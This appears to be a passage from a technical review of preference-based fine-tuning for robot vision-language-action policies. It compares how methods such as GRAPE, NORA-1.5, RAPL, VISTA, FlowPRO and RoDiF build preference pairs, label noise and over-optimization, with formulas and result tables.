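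A preference loss has no way to detect wrong labels, so the policy learns the scorer's mistakes. Random mistakes do limited harm. If a scorer accidentally picks a loose grasp over a firm one in 20% of pairs, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy implies an 80% preference for the firm grasp, which is weaker than it should be but in the right direction. Consistent mistakes are worse. If the scorer always rates the loose grasp higher, more data only strengthens the policy's preference for the loose grasp.

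### From an image to a ranking

GRAPE scores whole rollouts for the TPO loss. On the real robot, Zhang and colleagues build the score in four steps:

1. A vision-language model called Hamster takes the instruction and an image of the starting scene and divides the task into stages. Putting a grape on a plate becomes grasping it, moving it to the plate and placing it.
2. Image models (Grounded-SAM, or SAM with DINOv2) locate keypoints, which are the positions in the image that matter for each stage.
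3. GPT-4o writes a cost function for each stage. The function takes the keypoints and returns a number, with lower numbers for better execution. It can penalize collisions or a roundabout path.
4. A program combines the costs with task success and the policy's own log-likelihood.

For a rollout $\zeta$ with stage costs $C_1,\ldots,C_S$, the combined score is

$$R(\zeta) = \lambda_1 \log\pi(\zeta\mid q) + \lambda_2\prod_{i=1}^{S}e^{-C_i} + \lambda_3\, I_{\text{success}}(\zeta),$$

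where $I_{\text{success}}$ is 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 otherwise.

Zhang and colleagues multiply the stage terms instead of adding the costs because a robot that does badly in an early stage is unlikely to do well later. But a product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum, so the middle term ranks rollouts in the same order as the total cost would, and an early collision counts no more than a late one with the same cost.

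The weights are also puzzling. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 0.01 and $\lambda_3$ to 2, and write that the three parts then contribute comparably. If the costs are never negative, the middle term, the external score, adds at most 0.01, while success adds 2. The external score could then change a ranking only when the other two parts are nearly tied. It would matter more if the generated functions often return strongly negative costs.

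Mistakes in this chain tend to be consistent. If GPT-4o writes a cost function that measures the distance to the wrong side of the plate, the same error affects the score of every rollout of that task. An object without a keypoint doesn't affect the cost, so the robot can knock it over without penalty.

### What each part of the score contributes

In the first version of *GRAPE*, Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation in SimplerEnv, removing one part of the score at a time. They also tried pairing a random success with a random failure.

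| How the pairs were chosen | Grasp rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | 67.29% | 43.11% |
| Without the policy's own log-likelihood | 62.02% | 38.56% |
| Without the stage costs | 58.88% | 36.83% |
| Random success and random failure | 55.21% | 34.63% |
| Without the success indicator | 54.73% | 34.36% |
| No preference training | 51.44% | 29.54% |

Scoring rollouts only by success labels gave a gain of about 5 percentage points over the fine-tuned policy, as did scoring them only by costs and log-likelihood. The full score, which combines all three, gave a gain of 13.6 points. Scoring both whether a rollout succeeded and how well the robot carried it out therefore seems to work better than scoring either alone.

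If each of the 19 test tasks had 50 attempts, differences of up to about 4.7 points between two rows could be due to chance. The stage costs contribute more than that (6.3 points), while the log-likelihood contributes slightly less (4.6 points). Zhang and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, which would show how much the result varies with the random seed alone.

The stage costs' contribution of 6.3 points is surprisingly large for a term that adds at most 0.01 to the score. The costs may often have been negative, the term may have decided many near-ties, or part of the gain may have come from variation between training runs.

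### Rewarding what the policy already finds likely

Including the policy's own log-likelihood makes the score partly circular. Training raises the probability of a rollout partly because the policy already considered it probable. The formula for the best policy shows the effect. In the first round, the policy that supplies the log-likelihood is also the reference policy. If $s(\zeta)$ is the rest of the score, then

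$$\pi^*(\zeta) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta)^{\,1+\lambda_1/\beta}\; e^{\,s(\zeta)/\beta}.$$

With β = 0.1, the exponent is 1.1. A rollout that was ten times as probable as another becomes 12.6 times as probable, even if both are equally good. Actual training can sharpen the policy more than this, because the pairs record only which rollout scored higher, not by how much.

The log-likelihood can even outweigh success. A 100-step rollout of OpenVLA has 700 tokens. Suppose the robot recovers from a slip with an unusual movement and completes the task, and the policy gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of 0.6. The log-likelihood is −358, which contributes −3.58 to the score, and success raises the total to −1.58. A failed rollout of the same length with a geometric mean of 0.8 scores −1.56, so the program would label the failure as chosen and the success as rejected.

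Zhang and colleagues defend the log-likelihood term by arguing that both an outside judge and the model itself should confirm that a rollout is good. They also describe it as a dense approximation of the success signal. This makes some sense, since a policy that has learned from good demonstrations probably gives low probability to flailing. But the term may have helped simply because it is a sum over steps, so longer rollouts score lower. At an average token probability of 0.75, each additional step lowers the score by about 0.02 points, and 100 additional steps cancel the whole bonus for success. Failed attempts often run until time is up, so a length penalty alone would move many of them to the bottom of the ranking. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of steps would separate the two explanations, but the ablation doesn't test this.

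### Scoring actions without running them

GRAPE has to run every rollout before scoring it. Hung and colleagues avoid this in NORA-1.5, a VLA with a three-billion-parameter backbone and a flow-matching action expert. From a recorded demonstration state, they sample several five-action chunks from the policy and score each one without executing it, so producing more pairs takes computing time but no robot time. All the chunks are generated from the same image and instruction, so the pairs exactly meet DPO's requirement of a shared input.

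Part of the score comes from a world model, a network that predicts what the camera will see after a given action. Hung and colleagues use V-JEPA2-AC, which has 1.3 billion parameters and predicts an embedding (a list of numbers that summarizes an image) in place of the image itself. Write $J(o)$ for the embedding of an image and $W(o_t,a)$ for the predicted embedding after chunk $a$. The score also includes the distance from the demonstrated chunk $a^*$, at half weight:

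$$R(a) = -\lVert J(o_{\text{goal}})-W(o_t,a)\rVert_1 \;-\; 0.5\,\lVert a^*-a\rVert_1 .$$

The goal image $o_{\text{goal}}$ is either the last frame of the demonstration or the frame five steps ahead, which Hung and colleagues call a subgoal.

Both parts have known flaws. The world model learned from limited data, and Hung and colleagues describe its predictions as noisy. The noise matters most when the goal is the final frame. Five actions into a long task, every candidate leaves the scene far from its final state, so the candidates' scores differ little and a modest prediction error can reverse their ranking. The distance term is precise, but it penalizes good alternatives to the demonstration. If the demonstrator went around an obstacle on the right, an equally good path on the left counts as a large error. The term also gives no guidance once the robot has left the demonstrated path.

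Hung and colleagues combine goal distance and action distance so that each can make up for the other's weakness. They add half the action distance to the goal distance and negate the sum, so a higher total is better. How well this works depends on units, because the two distances measure different things on different scales, and half the weight does not mean half the influence. Suppose the left-hand path has a goal distance of 0.30 and an action distance of 0.8, while the right-hand path has 0.32 and 0.1. The world model rates the left-hand path slightly better, but the totals are −0.70 and −0.37, so the program chooses the right-hand path.

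The distance term also contains no task information that imitation lacked, since $a^*$ was already the target of supervised fine-tuning. It does add the rejected chunks, which are the policy's own samples furthest from $a^*$.

### NORA-1.5 in simulation and on a robot

Hung and colleagues tested several versions of the score. SimplerEnv's visual matching setting places real photographs behind the simulated scene, and its variant aggregation setting changes the lighting, backgrounds and surrounding objects. The real-robot test used a Galaxea A1 arm, which does not appear in the pretraining data, on 13 tasks with ten attempts each.

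| Score used for the pairs | SimplerEnv, visual matching | SimplerEnv, variants | LIBERO | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning) | 77.9% | 70.7% | 94.5% | 56.9% |
| World model, final frame | 76.4% | 72.5% | 95.0% | not tested |
| World model, subgoal | 78.7% | 72.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Distance to demonstration | 81.2% | 72.5% | 94.9% | 57.7% |
| Final frame and distance | 82.8% | 71.9% | 94.8% | 61.5% |
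| Subgoal and distance | 79.0% | 73.0% | not tested | 70.0% |

On the real robot, successes rose from 74 to 91 in 130 attempts, a gain of 13 percentage points with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 25 points if the attempts are independent. Most of the gain came from tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, where success rose from 46% to 62%. The robot grasped the correct object in 84% of attempts, up from 72%, and needed 7.0 action chunks to reach it, down from 9.7. These experiments used the version of the model that outputs FAST tokens, because the flow-matching expert did worse with the small amount of real-robot data, so they do not test a surrogate likelihood.

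Combining the final frame with the distance did best in visual matching, but the subgoal version beat it by 8.5 points on the real robot. Choosing the scorer by its simulation results would therefore have missed most of the real-robot gain. Distance alone added 3.3 points in visual matching but less than one point on the real robot, where it did worse than no preference training on several tasks with distracting objects. Hung and colleagues think that real scenes allow more ways to succeed, so forcing the policy toward one recorded path does more harm there.

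A policy can get worse at a task when the score omits something the task requires. When Hung and colleagues used only the world model with the final frame for scoring, success at moving an object near another one fell from 78.7% to 73.9% in visual matching. They attribute the drop to the score measuring only closeness to the end state, when the task also requires the robot to avoid obstacles on the way.

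### From 20 human rankings to 200 synthetic ones

Some preferences are hard to derive from a demonstration or write as a cost function, such as wanting a robot to pick up a bag of crisps by its edge so that the crisps don't break. Tian and colleagues' method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), learns such a preference from a few human rankings, then uses the learned scorer to label the remaining examples.

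A person watches videos of the robot's rollouts in groups of three and ranks them. If video $i$ is best, $j$ second and $k$ worst, RAPL assumes that $j$ resembles $i$ more than $k$ does, in the respects this person cares about. It adjusts an image encoder $\phi$ to make the recorded rankings probable under

$$P(j \text{ is closer to } i \text{ than } k) = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)}+e^{-d(i,k)}}.$$

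The distance $d$ comes from optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match the frames of one video to those of another, with a cost $c$ for each pair of frames that do not look alike to the encoder. To score a new rollout, a program matches its frames to those of a preferred video $o_+$. With $\mu^*$ as the best matching, the reward for frame $t$ is

$$r(o^t) = -\sum_{t'} c\big(\phi(o^t),\phi(o_+^{t'})\big)\,\mu^*_{t,t'} .$$

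The method uses all of its human feedback to learn which visual details matter. Ordinary reward learning uses the same few labels to teach a network both what to look at and how to score it.

Tian and colleagues applied this to diffusion policies on a real Franka arm, with 20 human rankings per task. They then used the learned reward to generate 200 synthetic rankings for DPO training. The user wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle, pick up a fork by its handle and place it gently in a bowl, and hold a bag of crisps by the edge. For each policy, the user judged the robot's behaviour in 15 arrangements of each scene.

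| Source of the training pairs | Cup | Fork | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 human rankings, used directly | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL, from 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary reward network, from 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary reward network, from 60 rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Frame matching with an unadapted encoder (R3M) | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

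On average across the three tasks, RAPL matched direct training on 100 human rankings, though it trained on twice as many pairs. It clearly beat the ordinary reward network trained on the same 20 rankings. Its lead over the network trained on 60 rankings could be due to chance, given 45 tests per policy.

A poor scorer can make the policy worse, as the R3M row shows. R3M is an image encoder that other researchers trained on videos of people's daily activities. When its features replaced the adapted ones in the frame matching, only the preference labels changed and the DPO procedure stayed the same, but on two of the three tasks the policy ended up worse than before.

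RAPL's own errors are harder to see in these results. In a separate simulation where the true reward was known, RAPL's frame-by-frame reward had an average rank correlation with it of about 0.6, compared with 0.26 to 0.38 for the ordinary reward network. A scorer with that correlation is useful but still gets many close comparisons wrong. The matching also ignores the order of frames, so reversing a video doesn't change how closely it matches the preferred one. This hardly matters when every rollout starts with the object on the table, but it could matter for a task such as opening a drawer and closing it again. RAPL saves only labelling time, since the robot still has to perform the rollouts being scored.

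### Pairs built from recorded demonstrations

A preference pair needs no score if the way it is constructed determines its label. *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs in its method, VISTA, to make a policy's actions depend more on its camera image.

They first gave OpenVLA the real image and a heavily distorted copy at each step, and computed the KL divergence between the two action distributions. A value near zero means the policy would act the same way whatever it saw. Over 100 rollouts, successful attempts had higher values than failed ones. This is a correlation, and failure could partly cause the lower values, since a robot that has already failed often sees unfamiliar scenes.

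To build the pairs, a point-tracking program follows 900 points through the next eight frames of a demonstration. It discards the points that hardly move, picks 16 of the rest at random and draws their paths on the current image. The paths show where the hand and objects are about to go. The chosen behaviour is the demonstrated action chunk, which produced that motion, and the rejected behaviour is the chunk from another sample in the same training batch, so no robot or simulator has to run.

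The samples swap chunks in twos, so each chunk is chosen once and rejected once. Suppose a policy ignores its input and has a margin of $m$ for one of the two samples. Its margin for the other must be $-m$, and the average loss is

$$\tfrac12\big[-\log\sigma(m)-\log\sigma(-m)\big]\;\ge\;\log 2\approx 0.693 .$$

This is the loss at the start of training. To lower it, such a policy has to connect the action to the image or the prompt, because making some actions more common overall does not help.

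Future tracks can't be drawn on the image at run time, so Chen and colleagues train a copy of the policy on the ordinary images by imitation, with an added term that keeps its internal features close to those of the track-trained model. This step also lets VISTA improve OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs chunks of continuous actions directly and so has no action probabilities for DPO to compare. VISTA does the preference training on a token-based OpenVLA and transfers only the features to OpenVLA-OFT.

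On LIBERO, average success rose from 76.3% to 79.4% over 2,000 attempts per policy, and the 95% interval for the gain was roughly 0.5 to 5.7 points. The other test was CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which the robot attempts chains of five tasks in a setting it never trained in. OpenVLA went from 3.31 to 3.34 tasks completed per chain, which is no real change. OpenVLA-OFT improved from 3.87 to 4.02, a difference just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

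The preference loss may not account for all of the improvement. In an ablation on LIBERO's spatial suite, leaving out the feature-matching term lowered both success and dependence on the image, and plain imitation on a mixture of tracked and ordinary images did worse still. Neither comparison isolates the effect of DPO. Isolating it would require training a teacher on tracked images by imitation alone, then applying the same feature matching.

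VISTA's labels are wrong when two samples require nearly the same movement. If both robots are reaching straight down, the rejected action chunk is also correct, but the loss still pushes the policy to distinguish between the two. More often, the rejected chunk comes from an unrelated moment and is obviously wrong. Such pairs can teach the policy to use its visual input, but they include few near misses, such as a grasp one centimetre too far to the left.

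### Pairs made by adding noise

The easiest way to produce a bad action is to add random noise to a good one. For *CrossVLA*, Liu made about 200 pairs of action chunks per LIBERO suite by sampling from the fine-tuned policy, with noise whose standard deviation rose from 0.1 to 0.4. Liu does not state how the preferred chunk in each pair was chosen, but it was presumably the one with less noise.

This label measures an action's distance from the policy's usual action, not its consequences. It treats a wobble while the arm crosses empty space, which may be harmless, as equally bad as the same wobble at the moment of contact, which can knock an object over. Independent noise on every action also makes the motion jittery, and policies trained on smooth demonstrations rarely fail that way. In the driving experiment by Cai, Peng and Zhou, success fell by more than half when random actions replaced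 the policy's own actions as the rejected examples.

Liu's results leave it unclear whether noise pairs work. Liu reports a mean gain of 1.15 points for π0.5 over the 96.85% published by the model's developers, but there is no gain over the baseline result from Liu's own test.

OpenVLA improved more, with mean success rising from 62.75% to 73.2% under DoRA, a variant of LoRA that splits the adapted weights into a magnitude and a direction and trains them separately. Part of this gain may come from the test conditions, because Liu tested the baseline under one random seed and the trained policy under three. A single LoRA-trained checkpoint scored 54% on the long tasks under the baseline's seed and 64% under two others. The gain on the object suite, from 56% to 76%, holds under the baseline's seed, but 76% is still well below the 88.4% that OpenVLA's developers reported from imitation alone.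 Liu attributes the weak baseline to the decoding settings, under which the policy picks each token at random according to its probability. Training against noisy actions could reduce such a policy's random errors by concentrating probability on its most likely tokens, without teaching it anything new about the task. Running both policies with the most probable token at each step would test this explanation.

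## Preference pairs from human corrections and rankings

People can supply preference pairs by taking control when the robot is about to fail, or by watching recorded rollouts and choosing the better one. Taking control also provides a demonstration of what the robot should have done, which rankings lack, but rankings can capture preferences about how a robot completes a task as well as whether it does.

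### What a takeover implies

When an operator takes control, researchers usually assume that the person's next actions are better than the ones the robot would have taken. *PreferenceFlow* pairs the person's actions with chunks sampled from the policy, but notes that these comparisons become noisier over longer stretches because the person reacts to each new image, while the robot plans its chunk from the first one.

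A takeover does not show when the error began. An operator who grabs the controls as a plug touches the rim of a socket may be reacting to a misalignment that started two seconds earlier. APO penalizes the last ten actions, which is a guess at when the error began. A takeover also does not show how bad the robot's action was, since a near-collision and a slightly slow approach get the same label.

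The pairs also confound the quality of an action with its source, because every chosen action comes from a person and every rejected one from the policy. People steering a robot by hand move it differently than a trained network does, so training can lower the loss by favouring motion that resembles hand steering, whether or not it helps with the task.

### When the correction is imperfect

The operator's own action may be clumsy. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy*, allow for this by treating the correction as the centre of a region of acceptable actions. If $a^+$ is the person's action and $a^-$ the robot's, the region is

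$$\mathcal{A} = \big\{a : \lVert a-a^+\rVert \le r\,\lVert a^+-a^-\rVert\big\}, \qquad 0\le r\le 1 .$$

If the person steers to a point 10 millimetres from where the robot was heading and r = 0.5, any target within 5 millimetres of the person's point is acceptable. During training, the program samples action chunks from the current policy, replaces any action outside its acceptable region with the person's action, and trains on the result with the ordinary denoising loss. The robot's original action sets the size of the region, but no term in the loss pushes the policy away from that action.

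Li and colleagues compared this method with imitation alone and with imitation plus a DPO loss on four simulated tasks. A program served as the teacher, and in the noisy condition they added Gaussian noise to its corrections.

| Average success rate | Accurate corrections | Noisy corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Region of acceptable actions | 91.8% | 86.5% |
| Imitation of the correction | 87.8% | 71.1% |
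| Imitation with a DPO loss | 69.1% | 62.1% |

Noise lowered imitation's success rate by 17 percentage points and the DPO version's by only 7. This may be because a clumsy correction can still be better than the robot's action, so the preference label remains correct even when the correction is a poor target for imitation. But the DPO version did worst in both conditions. It lifted an object with two arms in 52% of attempts, compared with 93% for imitation. Li and colleagues suggest that specifying only which of two action chunks is better constrains the policy too weakly in a large action space.

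In a test on a real arm, the task was to insert a T-shaped object into a U-shaped one. After 50 demonstrations, neither the region method nor imitation succeeded from any of 40 difficult starting positions. After 40 more episodes with corrections, the region method succeeded from 35 of those positions and imitation from 23. Part of the gap may arise because the operator was correcting the region-trained policy, so the corrections matched its mistakes more closely than the imitation policy's.

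In a table-assembly task, both methods did better with 30 demonstrations plus corrections than with 60 demonstrations, although the two data sets were about the same size. The corrections helped more because they were concentrated on the insertions, where the robot failed. In the demonstrations, 41% of the steps were spent tightening the parts, which was not the main cause of failure.

### Rewinding the robot and the scene

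*FlowPRO*, from June 2026, describes a way to have the robot execute both halves of a pair from nearly the same starting point:

1. The operator watches the policy work and stops it when a failure seems imminent.
2. The robot moves back to an earlier position, as far back as the operator chooses. The program saves what the robot did from that point onward as the rejected trajectory.
3. A virtual-reality headset displays the camera image stored at that earlier moment, and the operator puts the objects back to match it.
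4. The operator steers the robot through the correct movement, which becomes the chosen trajectory.

Tencent's report *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) describes the same procedure but presents the stored image as a reference for resetting the scene when it has changed.

The operator's choice of how far to rewind also marks roughly where the error began. An ordinary takeover doesn't show this. The robot actually took the rejected actions, so they don't have to be guessed. As with any takeover, though, it is unknown whether the robot would have recovered. The two starting states match only as closely as a person can arrange objects to fit a picture. That may be close enough for a pencil case on a table, but one of the tasks is inserting a USB plug, which requires sub-millimetre accuracy. *FlowPRO* lists its reliance on a person to decide when and how far to rewind as a limitation, and proposes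 a learned failure detector to trigger the rewind.

### Filling in the missing good action

The chosen and rejected trajectories share only their starting state. Every later state has one recorded action chunk, but the loss requires two. For a state on the failed path, *FlowPRO* constructs the missing good chunk by steering the hand back to the corrected path.

The program first finds the point M′ on the corrected path that is closest to M, using the distance

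$$d = \lVert p_M-p_{M'}\rVert + 0.5\,\theta(M,M') + 0.2\,\lvert g_M-g_{M'}\rvert ,$$

where $p$ is the position of the hand, θ the angle between the two orientations in radians, and $g$ the gripper opening from 0 to 1. With positions in metres, a difference of about 2.3 degrees counts as much as two centimetres, and the difference between an open and a closed gripper counts as much as 20 centimetres. The program will therefore rarely match a state where the robot holds an object to one where its gripper is open.

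It then takes the 50 steps that follow M′ on the corrected path, which last one second. The first 35 steps of the new chunk form a bridge from M to the 35th of those points, called J. The remaining 15 follow the corrected path exactly. The bridge is a cubic Bézier curve, a smooth curve defined by four control points:

$$B(u) = (1-u)^3P_0 + 3(1-u)^2u\,P_1 + 3(1-u)u^2P_2 + u^3P_3, \qquad 0\le u\le 1 .$$

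$P_0$ is the hand's position at M and $P_3$ its position at J. $P_1$ is halfway between them. $P_2$ is behind J along the corrected path's direction of travel, at 0.4 times the distance from M to J, so that the curve reaches J heading in the same direction as the corrected path. The program does not use the robot's direction at M, because it was part of the error. It also turns the hand gradually from its orientation at M to its orientation at J and changes the gripper opening at a constant rate.

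Suppose a plug should descend straight into a socket, but on the failed path it is 4 millimetres too far to the right. The corrected path descends 0.2 millimetres per step, and the hand's orientation and grip are the same on both paths. Positions below give the sideways offset and the height in millimetres.

| Point | Offset | Height |
|---|---|---|
| M, on the failed path ($P_0$) | 4 | 20 |
| M′, closest point on the corrected path | 0 | 20 |
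| $P_1$, halfway from M to J | 2 | 16.5 |
| $P_2$, behind J | 0 | 16.2 |
| J, 35 steps after M′ ($P_3$) | 0 | 13 |
| End of the chunk | 0 | 10 |

At step 18, halfway through the bridge, the hand has an offset of 1.25 and a height of 16.4. By step 35 it has reached the corrected path, which it follows down for the last 3 millimetres. This constructed chunk becomes the chosen action at M. The rejected action is what the robot did over the 50 steps after M, which took the plug toward the rim. The curve reaches J in the right direction but about 40% faster than the corrected path, because the rule fixes the direction of arrival but not the speed.

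States on the corrected path have no bad action to compare with, so the program uses the operator's action chunk as both the chosen and the rejected example. The contrastive gradient then cancels, leaving an imitation term and a term that keeps the policy near the reference policy.

A curve drawn without accounting for obstacles could pass through the wall of the socket. *FlowPRO* reduces this risk by excluding starting points from the last 50 steps (one second) of the failed path, where a collision is most likely. Failed segments shorter than one second therefore provide no pairs. The bridges are also short, typically a few millimetres to a centimetre, and *FlowPRO* reports no failed rollouts caused by the interpolation.

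These safeguards cover the hand's path but not the state of the objects. If the pen has already slipped in the gripper at M, returning the hand to the corrected path does not straighten the pen, yet the loss still treats the constructed chunk as correct. No robot executes that chunk before training, so its label is based on geometry rather than an observed result.

### Ranking recorded rollouts

A person can compare recordings without knowing how to steer a robot, and the robot does not have to wait while they do it. The difficulty is deciding what "better" means. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan et al., 2026) gives the example of two videos of a robot serving toast. In one, the robot uses its gripper fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic. In the other, it uses the spatula but drops the toast.

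In their method, an annotator watches two rollouts side by side and marks which is better, or marks them as equal, separately for each of several criteria such as speed, smoothness and damage. For the toast task, annotators wrote the criteria themselves and produced 41 different labels. The other three real-robot tasks used fixed lists. A reward model learns to score a rollout on any named criterion, and a version of π0.5 then learns to imitate all the rollouts with their scores in the prompt. At run time, the user asks for high scores. Like π0.7, which has quality labels in its prompts, this method uses imitation rather than a preference loss.

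Each policy made 20 attempts per task. Average success was 75% with separate criteria, 34% with a similar number of overall judgements, and 31% with imitation of the original demonstrations. On the toast task, the policy trained with separate criteria succeeded 14 times, the one trained on overall judgements twice, and imitation three times. Torne and colleagues used the same policy training for both kinds of judgement, so the gap suggests that a single overall label loses much of what the annotator noticed.

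The criteria can also change as the policy improves. When the robot was learning to fold shorts, early labels mostly concerned whether each fold happened, while later ones concerned wrinkles and the alignment of the finished garment.

### What the labels cost

Few papers report how long people worked, and those that do measure different things.

| Source | What a person did | Amount per task | Reported effort |
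|---|---|---|---|
| *FlowPRO* | Rewound, reset the scene and demonstrated | 90 to 161 trajectory pairs over three rounds | Operator survey, no times |
| *PreferenceFlow* | Took over during rollouts | 50 episodes | 2 to 5 seconds of takeover per episode |
| Torne and colleagues | Compared videos on several criteria | 239 to 325 video pairs | 1.85 times as fast per label as overall judgements |
| Tian and colleagues | Ranked videos | Up to 200 rankings | About a day for 200 |

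The takeovers in *PreferenceFlow* total two to four minutes per task. At 30 steps a second, overlapping ten-step windows give roughly 50 to 140 pairs per episode if the takeover is continuous. But the pairs from one takeover are nearly identical, and the operator had to watch every episode to know when to step in.

Judging separate criteria is faster per label because the time spent watching each pair of videos is spread over several labels. On the toast task, each pair received about five labels, so giving them all would have taken about 2.7 times as long as making one overall judgement. Torne and colleagues found that collecting a full matching set of overall judgements for the shorts task would take too many resources.

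Resetting the scene seems to be the main burden on *FlowPRO*'s operators. In a survey of operators, roughly 80% or more of the answers were favourable on physical effort, ease of learning, promptness of rewinding and willingness to use the system again, but only 56% agreed that resetting between trials was quick and easy. *FlowPRO* does not report how many operators answered. Its 487 pairs across four tasks were in addition to 1,760 ordinary demonstrations, so corrections were a small part of the total human work.

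### Wrong labels and RoDiF's correction

*RoDiF*, from February 2026, tests how many labeling errors a diffusion policy can tolerate. It models the errors people make when they press the wrong button, get tired or change their minds as reversed labels. Its five simulated tasks can each be completed in more than one way, such as passing obstacles on the left or on the right. The researchers chose one way as preferred and labeled every rollout done that way as better than every rollout done another way. In the obstacle task, 20 preferred and 20 other rollouts gave 400 pairs. To imitate human error, a program then permanently reversed the labels on a random share of the pairs.

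Once a policy has learned the true preference, the pairs with reversed labels are the ones it orders wrongly, so plain DPO gives them the most weight. *RoDiF* instead treats each comparison as a vote, which a policy wins if its DPO margin $m_i$ is positive. The policy does not have to win every vote. If at most a share γ of the labels is wrong, winning a share 1 − γ is enough. With the yes-or-no vote softened into a sigmoid and the scale factors set to 1, the loss over $N$ comparisons is

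$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RoDiF}} = -\log\sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(m_i) - (1-\gamma)N\right).$$

Under *RoDiF*, a pair's influence on the update is proportional to $\sigma(m_i)\,\sigma(-m_i)$, which is largest when the margin $m_i$ is zero. At a margin of −4, where the policy's ranking strongly contradicts the label, DPO gives a pair a weight of 0.98, about twice that of a pair with zero margin. *RoDiF* gives it only 7% of the weight of a zero-margin pair. This reduces the effect of false labels, but also of correct labels that strongly contradict the policy's ranking.

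The value of γ also matters. At the start of training every margin is zero, so each soft vote counts as one half. If γ is above 0.5, the total already exceeds the threshold and the loss provides little training signal. This may be why γ = 0.8 worked poorly in a test with 20% reversed labels.

Each cell below gives the success rate, followed by the share of rollouts that used the preferred way.

| Task | Before training | No reversed labels | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
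|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 78% / 20% | 88% / 88% | 86% / 86% | 84% / 84% |
| Pushing blocks | 58% / 20% | 53% / 68% | 56% / 75% | 54% / 66% |
| Sorting blocks | 82% / 23% | 84% / 38% | 79% / 34% | 84% / 33% |
| Aligning a box | 5% / 82% | 12% / 90% | 8% / 89% | 8% / 86% |
| Stacking blocks | 23% / 26% | 29% / 52% | 25% / 43% | 27% / 41% |

In *RoDiF*, reversing 30% of the labels reduced preferred behaviour by 2 to 11 percentage points and barely changed success rates. Plain DPO did about as well as the paper's method with clean labels, but worse as more labels were reversed. Differences between other methods are harder to interpret. On the obstacle task, SimPO, a preference loss without a reference policy, succeeded in 43% of attempts with clean labels, 10% with 20% of labels reversed, and 27% with 30% reversed. More label errors should not improve performance, so results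 probably vary widely by chance between training runs.

The test's random label reversals are also easier to handle than real human error. Each preferred rollout in the obstacle task appears in 20 pairs, so with 20% of labels reversed, it is still marked as preferred in about 16. A person who misjudges a rollout, for example because the camera hid a collision, would probably mislabel most of its pairs. On two of the tasks, the researchers also adjusted γ to the share of reversed labels, which would be unknown in practice. The other three used γ = 0.45 throughout, including with clean labels, so the method does not seem to need the exact share.

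### Whose preferences the data hold

Most of these labels record whether the robot was succeeding. In *FlowPRO*, an operator steps in to prevent a failure, and almost anyone watching would agree that the plug should go into the socket. The labels may still reflect the operator's habits, such as approaching from the left or moving slowly near the table, because the chosen trajectory includes everything the operator did.

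When the data do concern style, researchers have usually defined the preference in advance. *RoDiF* specifies the preferred ways of completing a task, and the cloth-folding study by Moletta and colleagues specified folding styles. Even the formality of a table setting in the work of Torne and colleagues follows a rule: a small plate to the left of the main plate is the most formal, and one to the right is the least. Criteria such as smoothness and carefulness leave more room for personal judgement. The paper's contribution statement credits three of its four authors with the real-robot experiments, including preference collection.

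*Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) suggests that the choice of rater matters. Six people each compared two policies in 20 pushing scenes and 20 pouring scenes, without knowing which policy was which. All six preferred the same policy in most scenes of both tasks, but they agreed only moderately on individual scenes, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45 for pushing and 0.37 for pouring, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers used these judgements to evaluate finished policies, but a preference loss trains on individual comparisons, where the raters differed.

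Pooling labels from more people would reduce individual errors but would not resolve differences in taste. If half the users want a fast robot and half a gentle one, the Bradley-Terry model fits a single hidden reward to all of them and may give neither quality any weight. Separate criteria avoid this because each user can request a different combination from the same policy. Torne and colleagues tested this kind of control by having one policy put a cube in a specified bowl out of three. It succeeded in 81% of attempts, but they have not tested it with users who disagree.

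## Over-optimization and loss of existing skills

Preference training can damage a policy even when every label is correct. In over-optimization, the training loss keeps falling while the robot gets worse at the behaviour the preference pairs were meant to teach. The robot can also lose skills it had before preference training. This skill loss shows up on other tasks or under other conditions, so a study that tests only the trained task can miss it.

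### How the chosen action can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected actions, so it can fall while both actions become less probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this likelihood displacement and showed that it can occur without long answers or large data sets. Several earlier papers on language models had noticed the drop and attributed it to such complications.

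One study trained language models with DPO on a single prompt whose two answers were one token each. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, on average over ten runs. Most of the lost probability seems to have gone to harmless variants such as "yes". When the smaller OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. In a larger test, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

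Part of the cause is how these models score tokens. The network turns the input into a vector $h$ and scores each token $z$ by the dot product of $h$ and the token's vector $W_z$. A training step on a chosen token $w$ and a rejected token $l$ moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$, so each token's score changes in proportion to $W_z\cdot(W_w-W_l)$. If $W_w$ and $W_l$ are similar, their difference has only a small component along $W_w$, and a third token's score may rise more than the chosen token's.

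OpenVLA's movement bins are also tokens. Suppose their vectors lie roughly along a line, in order, and a preference pair favors bin 100 over bin 103. The difference between the preferred and rejected vectors then points toward lower bin numbers, so training raises the log-probability of bin 1 more than that of bin 100. A correction of three bins could become a large, sudden movement in that direction. This is a guess about robots, since Razin and colleagues tested only language models, but it follows from the same equation.

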